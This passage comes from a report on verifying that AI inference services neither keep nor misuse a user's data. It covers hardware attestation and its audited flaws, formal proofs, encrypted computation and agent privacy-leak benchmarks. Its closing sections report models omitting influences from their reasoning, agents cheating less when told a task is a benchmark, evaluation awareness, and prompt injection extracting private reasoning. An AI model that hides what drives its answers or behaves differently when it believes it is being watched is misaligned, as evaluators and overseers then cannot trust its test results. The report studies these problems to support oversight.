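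Two other discoveries in 2026 show how easily large stores of prompts can go undetected. In October, the news site Cybernews found that 302.ai, which sells access to many AI models, had left a storage area open to the public. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that it held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. No malicious access was confirmed, so a canary in one of those chats might never have been triggered.

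Dexter (2026), in *Исследователь купил 6 ТБ данных Anthropic Claude с китайского LLM-маршрутизатора*, describes a researcher who bought six terabytes of Claude traffic from a Chinese LLM router. The data contained access keys for Xiaomi, Huawei and government bodies. A customer's agreement with Anthropic would not have protected this data, because the router had its own copy.

Investigators found these stores because one operator had left its files unprotected and another had offered its files for sale. A provider that kept the patient's letter in a well-secured database and never opened it would not be exposed in either way. To rule out such a copy, a verifier needs evidence about the software that handled the letter and every place that software could write data.

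## Hardware attestation and formal proofs about the serving software

Some server chips can run programs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The chip can sign a statement of which software is running there. Users can check this statement remotely before sending any data, a process called remote attestation.

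### How a client checks a server

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles for AI services that run in trusted execution environments (TEEs). It requires the hardware to prevent even the server's operating system from reading the TEE's memory, to turn off debugging tools that could observe or alter the program, and to be able to produce a signed report on the software it has loaded.

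Suppose the patient's phone is about to send her letter to such a service. As the server starts, it computes a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it, and combines the fingerprints into a single value called a measurement:

$$m_{\text{new}} = H(m_{\text{old}}, H(x)),$$

where $x$ is the next piece of software and $H$ is a cryptographic fingerprint function. Changing one character in any piece changes the final measurement, and nobody can feasibly find different software that produces the same one.

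The chip signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The phone checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of a published build. Outsiders learn the most from this comparison when they can read the source code, compile it themselves and get the same measurement.

The phone must also make sure that the letter goes to the software identified in the report and not to another machine. That software therefore creates a pair of encryption keys inside the TEE, keeps the private key in protected memory, and puts a fingerprint of the public key in the report. The phone encrypts the letter with the public key, so only that software can decrypt it.

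Large language models usually run on GPUs, chips separate from the main processor, so the protection has to extend to them. In one design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the letter stays encrypted until it is inside the GPU. In another, a TEE on the main processor decrypts the letter and encrypts it again for a TEE on the GPU. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that this protection slows a Llama model with 8 billion weights by under 7% and one with 70 billion by almost nothing.

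A TEE doesn't automatically erase the data it has processed. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that operators constantly start and stop machines but need some data to survive. A key service can therefore give a long-lived key to any machine with an acceptable attestation report, and a new machine can then decrypt what an older one stored. Whether data is kept depends on the program, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the data's owner be able to audit its path through the program and confirm that nothing saves, copies or logs it. They treat this as optional, but without it the owner has to trust whoever wrote the program.

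### Services that use attestation

Apple released Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to run AI tasks that are too demanding for its devices. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, describes such systems as meant to prevent the company from reading users' data, even if it has full administrative access to the servers.

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, but a model on a server can't summarize a conversation without reading it. Meta's Private Processing runs the model in TEEs built on AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs, for users who opt in. *Private AI* (Sun and Guzzo, 2026) presents TikTok's version, which the company made open source in December 2025. This version also separates the user's identity from the request.

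Smaller companies such as Tinfoil, Venice and NEAR AI sell access to models in TEEs. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review from September, found that the model services of the largest providers (Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic) did not offer attested inference to customers. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference.

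### Flaws in WhatsApp's attestation

The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system before its launch and found 28 issues, eight of them severe. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* explains several of them.

One flaw concerned settings that the system loaded after it had computed the measurement. These included environment variables, which programs read when they start. On Linux, the LD_PRELOAD variable makes a program load extra code. A malicious Meta employee could have used it to add code that sent every message to a secret server. The phone would not have detected this code, because it was not one of the pieces $x$ that went into the measurement. Meta now allows only harmless characters in these variables and checks for dangerous variables such as LD_PRELOAD.

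Another flaw made it possible to reuse old reports, because they contained no timestamp and no random value from the phone. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have copied its report and connection keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and shown the same report to every phone that connected. The signature would have been genuine and the measurement correct. Meta fixed this by putting a random value from the phone into each report, so a report from one connection doesn't work for another.

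The auditors also found that false descriptions of the server's hardware could give a fake device access to protected memory, and that the system accepted outdated AMD firmware that reported itself as up to date. Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were minor.

Trail of Bits attributes the problems to how Meta built the system, not to TEEs as such. More recent research makes that distinction less clear. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes an attack studied in work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, in which the phone checks a genuine server's report but encrypts its data for a malicious machine. A random number doesn't prevent this, because it shows only that the report is new, not that it came from the machine at the other end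 of the connection. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none stopped the attack. WhatsApp's Private Processing was among the affected systems.

### When approved software leaks

Even if every part of the attestation works, the phone can verify only which program is running. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) gives the example of an approved program that answers correctly but also logs the prompt on the unprotected part of the machine. The measurement still matches the published build, because the logging code is in that build. Someone reading the source could find this code, but it is difficult to check by hand what a large program does in every situation.

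Kang's group had earlier audited six AI services that use TEEs and found nine recurring types of failure. A service could pass verification while running a model other than the approved one, or without anyone having checked the settings used to generate the answer. Some evidence also did not show that the processor and the GPU had handled the same request. The patient's phone might then receive a valid report from each chip even though an unprotected GPU had processed her letter.

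Developers can deal with that last problem by making the GPU check part of the measured software. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system in which the model server starts only after a program has checked the GPU's report. The phone relies on the measured software to examine the GPU's evidence instead of doing so itself, which is reasonable if someone has examined that software.

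The protection failed in different ways in two break-ins in late 2026. At NEAR AI, the attacker exploited software inside the TEE. The company ran its models with SGLang, an open-source program with a control function that can turn incoming data into running code. According to Miller, operators are supposed to protect this function with a password, but NEAR AI had never set one. A bug in the company's own proxy then let an outside request reach the function. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that on 8 November the intruder could have observed requests on one server, including confidential ones. The TEE had kept the operator out, as intended, but it couldn't stop an attacker running code inside it.

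In the Phala incident described earlier, the attacker could read requests for almost three weeks. Kang cites it as a case where the hardware worked as designed. Miller adds that the server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection, and that the attacker first got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard. He thinks a TEE would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. The two accounts are compatible, since a chip can work as designed on a server that isn't using its protection.

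A phone that verified the server's report should have refused to send anything to a server in this mode. But the affected requests came through OpenRouter, and customers who send prompts to a router may never see the host's report. Miller writes that the open-source developer Steve Phillips had already reported similar problems with Phala's production traffic. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) describes a different incident that year. By June, an attacker had used a flaw in Phala's cloud service to add a malicious script to some customers' protected machines, where it may have read decrypted settings.

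Encryption can also fail to protect the answer. In Venice's system, the phone encrypts the prompt and includes a key that the TEE should use to encrypt the answer. Miller reports that this key is sent in the unencrypted part of the message, which Venice's server rewrites. An insider at Venice could therefore substitute a different key and read the answers. If the assistant replied "Your epilepsy follow-up is on 3 May", the insider would learn the diagnosis without decrypting the letter.

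### Who examines the evidence

Most users will never inspect a measurement, so they depend on someone who has. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind Venice, NEAR AI and Phala, in which the company zkSecurity reviewed a shared component in 2025. Most of the other reviews come from volunteers. Four reviews, including Miller's own, missed the problem with Venice's answer key.

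Volunteers came close to preventing the attack on NEAR AI. A company called teemoon, which makes an app for the service, noticed in August that the control functions had no password. In September it noted that only NEAR AI's proxy protected them from outside requests. But it didn't find either the function that could run code or the bug in the proxy.

In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar (2026) examined another part of this chain in August, the Phala-operated TEE that first decrypted prompts sent through Venice. Bednar found that the TEE used a development version of its system software and built its program at each start using previously saved files. The measurement therefore didn't identify the exact program that would read the prompt. WhatsApp's environment variables left the same kind of gap, but here the unmeasured part was the main program.

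Some of this checking can be automatic. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry, examines the evidence from several providers every day. This should catch a server whose measurement suddenly changes or a provider that stops publishing its reports. But under the registry's method, people must still judge some questions, including whether the approved program contains a back door.

### Physical attacks

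In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat TEEs from Intel and AMD by placing a small device between the processor and its memory. The data in memory are encrypted, but an attacker can use the device to record them, look for repeated patterns or feed old data back to the processor. In one attack, researchers extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can produce a genuine-looking report for software that runs without any protection.

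Intel and AMD replied that their products weren't designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. Similar attacks have continued. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes one that replays old encrypted data. The attacker needs both control of the server and a device on the memory connection.

The manufacturers' reply is important here because a provider that owns the server has this kind of access. A provider is very unlikely to attach such a device through carelessness, but a deceptive one could do so deliberately. It would succeed only if no one else in the company or the data centre reported it, so secretly copying millions of letters this way is much harder than switching on a log.

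One response is to have a second party certify where the server is. *Mind the Gap* describes a protocol that combines a signature from the chip manufacturer with one from the data centre's operator. Intel has announced its own scheme against physical attacks, called Platform Ownership Endorsement, and Phala says it is working with Intel and others on a common standard. Certification by the operator could help if a small provider rents servers from a large cloud company, because the provider's employees can't open them. It helps much less if the provider owns the data centre, because the provider would be certifying its own servers.

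The patient would also have to trust the cloud company's statement. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* objects that some cloud companies check the hardware with their own secret software and give clients only a signed result. Microsoft's service is its main example. This gives clients less independent evidence than the word "attestation" suggests.

### Proofs about the software

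Attestation would be much more informative if someone had proved that the approved program couldn't store or leak a prompt. Researchers have worked on such proofs for several years. *A Verified Confidential Computing as a Service Framework for Privacy Preservation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "proof of being forgotten" for evidence that a program in a TEE neither leaks a user's secrets nor retains them after it finishes.

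Kang's December 2026 post applies the idea to language models. His project, Confine, has two systems. The researchers designed one of them, a service called Verity, so that they could prove properties of it. It runs Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million weights. They proved that a successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that it returns through the requesting client's encrypted channel.

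This is a form of noninterference between customers. Suppose the program processes the patient's letter and then reuses the same memory for a stranger's question. Numbers from her letter left in the key-value cache could affect the stranger's answer even if the program never reads outside the memory it is allowed to use, so ordinary checks for memory errors would miss the problem. Verity's proof excludes this influence, and the researchers also verified the service's rules for reusing private memory.

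The other system, Bastion, is a proof about llama2.c, an existing short program for running Llama 2 models. Its author wrote the program mainly to be easy to read. Kang's group and the company Intrinsic Technologies left the source code unchanged and proved that the compiled program can't create, change or delete files. It can write output only to one private channel.

The proof covers any weights in the format of Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, because the weights affect which words the program produces but not what it can do with files. Showing that the program can't save the letter to disk therefore doesn't require understanding how the model represents epilepsy.

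Confine's guarantees depend on several assumptions. A formal proof covers every execution within a mathematical description of the system, so it can fail if the machine behaves differently. The TEE has to protect the program's memory and sign accurate reports, so a physical attack could undermine both systems. The client also has to check the report and refuse any program other than the proved one. A proof about Phala's production software wouldn't have protected anyone who sent a prompt to the server in developer mode.

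The programs are also much simpler than those of a commercial service. A service such as NEAR AI's uses SGLang and several GPUs, processes many requests at once, and often lets the model call outside tools, which a proof about the model server wouldn't cover. The proof about Bastion ends at the private channel, so any program that receives the output needs its own proof. A proof could still rule out the kind of bug found at NEAR AI, because a program proved never to run incoming data as code can't have it.

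### Computing on encrypted data

With fully homomorphic encryption, the patient wouldn't have to trust the provider's hardware or software to keep her letter secret. Her phone encrypts the letter, the server runs the model on the encrypted numbers, and the phone decrypts the result with a key the server never has.

A server can calculate with numbers it doesn't know. In a simplified example, the phone needs the sum of 3 and 4, so it adds a random number to each, say 50 and 80, and sends 53 and 84. The server returns their sum, 137, and the phone subtracts the 130 it added to get 7. Homomorphic encryption uses far more complicated mathematics so that the server can also multiply. Developers replace the model's other operations, such as division, with approximations that use only addition and multiplication. The server can do only a limited number of multiplications in a row before it has to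 run a slow operation called bootstrapping, which allows it to continue.

*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Themis, that works this way. The server learns the length of the prompt, the model used and how long the calculation takes, but not the text or anything the model computes from it. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the calculation faster by dividing it efficiently among GPUs. Both systems process a prompt but don't generate an answer of many tokens. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a system, AR-HE, that also generates text, using the very small GPT-2 model.

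| System and model | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis, Llama 3 8B | Read 128 tokens | One H100 GPU | 366.4 s |
| TurboFHE, Llama 3 8B | Read 128 tokens | One H100 GPU | 94.5 s |
| TurboFHE, Llama 3 8B | Read 128 tokens | Eight H100 GPUs | 25.3 s |
| AR-HE, GPT-2 small | Process the prompt | One H100 GPU | 4,630 s |
| AR-HE, GPT-2 small | Generate one token | One H100 GPU | 544 s |

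Without encryption, one such GPU processes 128 tokens with Llama 3 8B in a small fraction of a second. With AR-HE, a ten-token answer would take nearly three hours. Most of this time goes into bootstrapping, which the server does 1,072 times for each generated token. The server also has to choose each token while the choice stays encrypted. But in Kanpak and Unat's measurements, letting the user's device choose instead saved only about 2% of the server's time.

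For Llama 3 8B, Kanpak and Unat project about 26 minutes of bootstrapping per generated token, even with a 32-token prompt. This could fall considerably, since one bootstrapping operation took 368 milliseconds in their system, while You and colleagues report about 19 milliseconds on the same type of GPU, though with different settings. A twentyfold improvement would still leave more than a minute per token.

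If the speed were acceptable, the provider's promise to delete the letter would matter much less. The provider could keep the encrypted letter for years, but without the key on the patient's phone it couldn't read the diagnosis or train a model to reproduce it. Someone could still steal the key from the phone or eventually break the encryption.

With this method, the server can't book the appointment, because it doesn't know which department the patient needs. Her phone would have to decrypt the answer and contact the clinic itself. Fan and colleagues, like Kanpak and Unat, also assume that the server performs the agreed calculation. A dishonest server could return a wrong answer even though it couldn't read the letter.

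### Proofs that an answer is correct

Zero-knowledge proofs of inference let a customer check that an answer came from the promised model. As with the proofs of training described earlier, the provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment, in this case to a model. It later attaches to an answer a proof that the model produced it. This would help a customer who suspects that the provider is charging for a large model but running a cheaper one.

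These proofs don't show that the provider discarded the customer's input. They hide the provider's secrets from the customer, but the provider can read the input throughout, so it could keep a copy and still produce a valid proof.

Making the proof can require the provider to keep information for longer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system in which the model answers at normal speed and a separate program constructs the proof afterwards. For a model with 600 million weights, constructing one proof took about 450 seconds. Until the proof is finished, the provider has to keep data from the calculation, including values computed from the letter. A customer who wanted both a proof of correctness and immediate deletion would therefore have to accept a delay in one of them.

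These proofs also take far longer to produce than the answers themselves. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds that they take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token to construct a proof. Where the developers reported the model's ordinary speed, proving was roughly 10 to 1,000 times slower. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times of 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight per token for a model with about 32 billion weights. At that rate, a proof for a 1,000-token letter would take about 15 to 24 seconds, but Sable doesn't yet hide anything from the person checking the proof.

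What a valid proof establishes also depends on the exact statement being proved. Song's system checks random samples of the calculation, so with its standard settings, a provider that skips just under half of the work might still pass. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) shows that a proof can be valid even if the committed weights make the calculation trivial, so the customer also needs some reason to believe that the weights belong to a real model.

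In principle, such a proof could still provide evidence of non-use. Suppose the patient asks for car insurance quotes a month after booking her appointment. The provider could prove that the quotes came from a model and instructions it had committed to before it received her letter. If the committed rules also prevented the provider from adding hidden text to her request, the letter couldn't have been in the model's context when it ranked the quotes. The proof would have to cover the whole calculation, because the provider could still change the order of a short list under Song's standard settings. It would not show whether the letter was still in a log.

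## Experiments on whether a model uses or reveals what it has been shown

Software that can't save the patient's letter still has to put the letter in the model's context. The model may then repeat the diagnosis to the wrong person, or the diagnosis may affect the model's output on another task. Outsiders can study both problems by experiment, because they can choose what a model reads and observe what it writes.

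### When a disclosure is a violation

The patient wants the clinic, but not her car insurer, to know about her epilepsy, so a test can't just count how often a model mentions it. Most researchers rely on contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. Under this theory, privacy depends on whether a flow of information follows the norms of the setting it came from, rather than on the information alone.

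*PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists the five things that define a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information, and the condition under which it is passed on. When the assistant books the appointment, it sends the clinic the patient's diagnosis on the condition that the clinic keeps it confidential. Changing only the recipient can make the flow inappropriate. In an example from *Loose Lips* (2026), a patient may reasonably share medical data with a physician but not with a bank's loan officer.

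The theory applies well to non-disclosure, because a disclosure is a flow of information from one party to another. It applies less well to non-use, because the diagnosis can change the order of the insurance quotes without being disclosed to anyone new.

### Disclosure tests up to 2025

ConfAIde, an early and simple test, typically gave a model one secret to protect and one piece of information to pass on. GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time. PrivacyLens turned short descriptions of sensitive situations into tasks for the model to carry out as an agent. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025) tested agents on realistic websites and found that they sometimes used sensitive information the task didn't require. It counts any such use as a leak, whoever receives the information.

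In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested assistants that remember a lot about their users. They invented ten people, each with about 147 personal details on subjects such as health, money and divorce. They put all of a person's details into the model's context and asked it to write messages for about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. A detail that one recipient needs may be inappropriate to share with another.

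GPT-5 labeled which details were appropriate to share for each task while playing three kinds of people, from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned. The researchers scored only the details on which all three agreed. For the average task, this left about seven details to share, 84 to withhold and 56 without a label. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) criticizes the published dataset for its many missing labels, though some are presumably missing because the researchers deliberately left out disputed details.

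Their main score is the share of details that a model revealed at least once to someone who shouldn't have received them, over all tasks and five attempts at each. It ranged from 15% for GPT-4o to 69% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-5 scored 25%, but this isn't the share of its messages that contained a leak, because the score accumulates over tasks and attempts. With one attempt per task, it rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. Counting leaks cumulatively makes sense because a user can't take back a detail once someone has read it. The scores may be too low, since they include only details that a message stated in full.

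### Current agents

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on newer models. The agents performed 936 tasks using tools for 11 applications, including Gmail, Google Docs and WhatsApp. No task required disclosing protected information, and no instruction asked for it. Some instructions could still lead an agent to overshare, for example by asking for a briefing that the recipient could understand without other documents. In one case, a human-resources employee asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra for an update on a job candidate, and the agent also sent the hiring manager a sensitive background-check record.

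| Model and agent software | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, first run | Tasks with a leak in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
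| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates are a poor guide to how often agents leak in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak. They are more useful for comparing agents. The same model leaked more with some agent software than with other software, so a verifier who tests a model alone can't assume that a product built on it will behave the same way.

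Some tasks also caused leaks repeatedly, while others rarely did. If Opus 5 in Claude Code had a 32.5% chance of leaking in every run of every task, 86% of the tasks would have had a leak within five runs ($1 - 0.675^5 \approx 0.86$), but only 46% did. A tester therefore learns more from trying new tasks than from repeating old ones.

Agents protected obviously sensitive data best. On average they leaked 17% of the credit card details and 29% of the US Social Security numbers, but 77% of the booking details and 85% of the personal preferences. They also broke health-privacy rules less often than general ones. This might not help the patient much, since an agent could withhold the word "epilepsy" and still tell her employer that she is at the neurology department on Tuesday.

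### Withholding secrets and still doing the job

A model could avoid every privacy violation by revealing nothing, but then it couldn't do tasks such as booking an appointment. Mireshghallah and colleagues therefore also measured how many of the necessary details each model shared. GPT-4o had the fewest violations but shared only 44% of these details, while Qwen-3 32B had the most violations and shared 58%. Prompting GPT-5 to be more careful reduced violations, but the model then left out more of what the recipient needed.

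*CI-Work* (2026), a test of agents in business settings, also found that passing on more of the necessary information correlated moderately (0.40) with leaking more.

Several results suggest that this trade-off is avoidable. In *CIMemories*, GPT-5 had fewer violations than OpenAI's earlier o3 and shared slightly more of the necessary details. Letting one Qwen model reason before answering reduced violations with almost no loss of necessary information. In Guo and colleagues' tests, Opus 5 in Claude Code completed nearly as many tasks as agents that leaked almost three times as often.

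Models seem to find it especially hard to separate necessary from unnecessary details on the same subject. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial details the office needed, but also 14% of those it didn't. Other mistakes were cruder, such as a message meant to explain symptoms to an emergency room that mentioned a withheld bonus of $3,500.

Instructions alone are a weak remedy. *GapLeak* (2026) reports that telling web agents to use only what they need only partly reduced disclosure, and the agents completed fewer tasks. It notes that the agents can still reach the more sensitive sources. When Mireshghallah and colleagues added more inappropriate details to GPT-5's memory while keeping the number of necessary ones constant, violations rose steadily. These results favour designs that keep a secret out of the model's context, which the next section covers.

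Training may work better than instructions. In 2025, Guangchen Lan and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for including the information a task required and leaving out the rest. The training used only about 700 artificial examples, but the models also leaked less on PrivacyLens, which wasn't part of the training. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) is a more recent attempt to align agents with contextual privacy.

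Later training can undo such progress even if it has nothing to do with privacy. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model fine-tuned to be more helpful may start volunteering details from its memory, for example by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

### Private details in the reasoning

A test that checks only a model's final answers can miss leaks in the reasoning the model writes beforehand. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) found that when models reasoned more, their answers became more cautious but their reasoning contained more private data.

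*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) found the same pattern with confidential records about other people. Depending on the model, between 3% and 49% of complete replies contained protected information only in the reasoning. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3 8B reduced the share of answers with a leak from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies then had a leak in either the answer or the reasoning. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference for any of them. Most models reasoned in English and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records, so a search for the original wording would have missed some leaks.

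How much this matters depends on who can read the reasoning. If the provider hides it from everyone, it is mainly one more text that could be logged. But Green and colleagues warn that private details can leak from the reasoning into an answer, and that an attacker can extract them with prompt injection (planting text that the model treats as an instruction). Customers may also store the reasoning in encrypted form without knowing what it contains, as described earlier.

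### The counterfactual test

A model can use information without revealing it to anyone. *BenchPreS* measures one form of this, in which a model applies a user's remembered preferences where they don't belong. For example, if the patient likes jokes in her chats, the assistant might put one in a formal complaint to the hospital. Even leading models had difficulty avoiding this, and models that followed preferences more closely also misapplied them more.

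The general way to detect silent use is to run the same task twice, changing only the secret, and compare the results. This is an experimental version of noninterference. For the insurance quotes, a tester writes one letter that mentions epilepsy and a copy that mentions migraine. If the letter names a drug that doctors prescribe only for epilepsy, she has to change that too, or the model could still infer the diagnosis. She keeps everything else the same, including the available quotes. She should also try a letter with no illness, because the assistant might treat epilepsy and migraine alike but favour healthy drivers.

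The model's random choices could also make two sessions differ. If the tester controls the software, she can use the same random numbers in both sessions, so that a difference in the order of the quotes comes from the letter (apart from small rounding effects in the hardware). Suppose she does this for 300 independent pairs, each with a different invented patient and set of quotes, and the order never changes. If the diagnosis affects the order in a fraction $p$ of such pairs, the probability of finding no difference is $(1 - p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when

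$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.00994.$$

She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the diagnosis changes the order in at most about 1% of such pairs. To lower the limit to 0.1%, she would need about 3,000 pairs with no difference.

The limit applies only to the kind of task she sampled, so she can't infer from it whether the assistant would write a weaker job application for someone with epilepsy. She also couldn't get the limit by running one patient's letter 300 times, because that would test only one case. Even for insurance quotes, 1% isn't negligible, because a service that handles a million such requests could still be changing the order for 10,000 people.

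Outsiders usually can't control the random numbers, so they have to compare frequencies instead. Suppose one insurer comes first in about half of the sessions. With $n$ sessions for each version of the letter, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two frequencies is about

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}.$$

With 300 sessions per version, this is 8 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take about 19,000 sessions per version.

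### Secrets that affect harmless answers

The tester in this example compares only the order of the quotes, but the diagnosis could affect the wording or length of the answer instead. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, looked for effects anywhere in the text. They gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them to protect it. The models refused all 160 direct requests for it. The researchers then made ordinary requests unrelated to the secret and trained another model to guess the number from the answers. For two of the eight models, the trained model guessed every two-digit secret in the test correctly, even though no sentence in the answers revealed the number.

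Fairoze and colleagues think the main cause of the leaks is suppression, in which a model systematically avoids the value it has to protect. If the secret is 47, that number might appear in the model's answers less often than others. Models with stronger suppression leaked more. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked far more with a long confidentiality policy than with a single line, so a provider that writes stricter instructions could make the leaks worse.

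This experiment favoured the attacker, who knew the length of the secret and could see many answers. Even so, with two of the models, the attacker never did better than chance at guessing secrets of four or more digits. The effect was also weaker in a more realistic test, where the researchers tried to infer from routine messages whether a user's memories included things like a health condition. Their detector flagged 64% of the cases where the memory was present and 32% of those where it was absent. That difference is good evidence that the memories affected unrelated messages, though an insurer who read the patient's messages could learn little from the detector about her in particular.

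A verifier can use the same idea to broaden the counterfactual test. She trains a classifier to tell "epilepsy" sessions from "migraine" sessions by everything the assistant produces, then tries it on new sessions. If it does reliably better than chance, the diagnosis is affecting the assistant's output. A classifier that fails doesn't rule out an effect, because it may not be good enough to detect one.

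### Hints that models use but don't mention

Reading the model's reasoning to see whether it mentions the diagnosis would be much easier. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested how reliable this is. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, so they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

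*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls reasoning faithful if the steps it describes match the process that produced the answer. It found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not completely faithful. According to the literature review in *Lie to Me* (2026), later research has shown that reasoning can appear faithful and still leave out a key factor, and that model families differ sharply in this.

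Newer models may be harder to check. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

A verifier can still learn something from the model's reasoning. If the model writes that a specialist insurer should go first because the patient has epilepsy, that is strong evidence that it used the diagnosis. If epilepsy doesn't appear in the reasoning, the verifier still needs the counterfactual test.

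### Jurors who hear inadmissible evidence

Courts have a similar problem when a jury hears something it shouldn't have, such as an illegally obtained confession. The judge can tell the jurors to disregard it but can't make them forget it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts in the direction it pointed, and that telling jurors to ignore it didn't eliminate the effect.

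The effect can also go the other way. *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence* notes that jurors sometimes try so hard to ignore damaging evidence that they lean towards the defendant. This resembles the suppression Fairoze and colleagues found, although the causes may be quite different. An assistant told to ignore the patient's epilepsy might avoid insurers that specialize in it, and the patient could then get worse quotes than if the letter had mentioned migraine. For the diagnosis to count as unused, it must make no difference in either direction.

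According to *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, appeals courts have repeatedly accepted an instruction to disregard as a sufficient safeguard, despite this research. A verifier likewise shouldn't accept a provider's assurance that it told the model to ignore the letter. She has a better option than the courts, because a tester can restart the same model from exactly the same point with one word changed. Researchers can't have the same juror hear a trial afresh without the confession, so they compare groups of people and estimate an average effect.

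### Models that recognize a test

All these experiments depend on a model behaving the same way in tests as in ordinary use. The AI Security Institute's December findings cast doubt on this. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting any differently. Anthropic has tried to find out how often this awareness affects what the model does by examining the model's internal state during its own audits. It linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says almost nothing about how much the model's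 behaviour changed, or in which direction.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured such a change directly. The experiment used a task on which models tend to cheat, and compared runs with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it went only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single task that had nothing to do with privacy. But a model that cheats less when it recognizes a test might also disclose less.

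Privacy tests may be easy to recognize, since they often involve invented people with unusually complete lists of secrets. The many leaks that Guo and colleagues observed are evidence of a problem even if the agents recognized the test. A clean result is less convincing, because if the assistant recognized all 300 pairs of insurance sessions as a test, the 1% limit might not apply to sessions with real customers.

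A tester could check for this by adding peralice's line to half of her sessions, although a model that already treats the sessions as likely tests might behave the same way in both halves. A provider could also copy real sessions, change one detail in each copy, and compare the outputs. The model would be less likely to treat these copies as tests, because almost everything in them would be genuine. But the provider would need the patient's permission, since using her letter to check for misuse isn't part of booking her appointment.

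## Systems that must read information before permission to use it is settled

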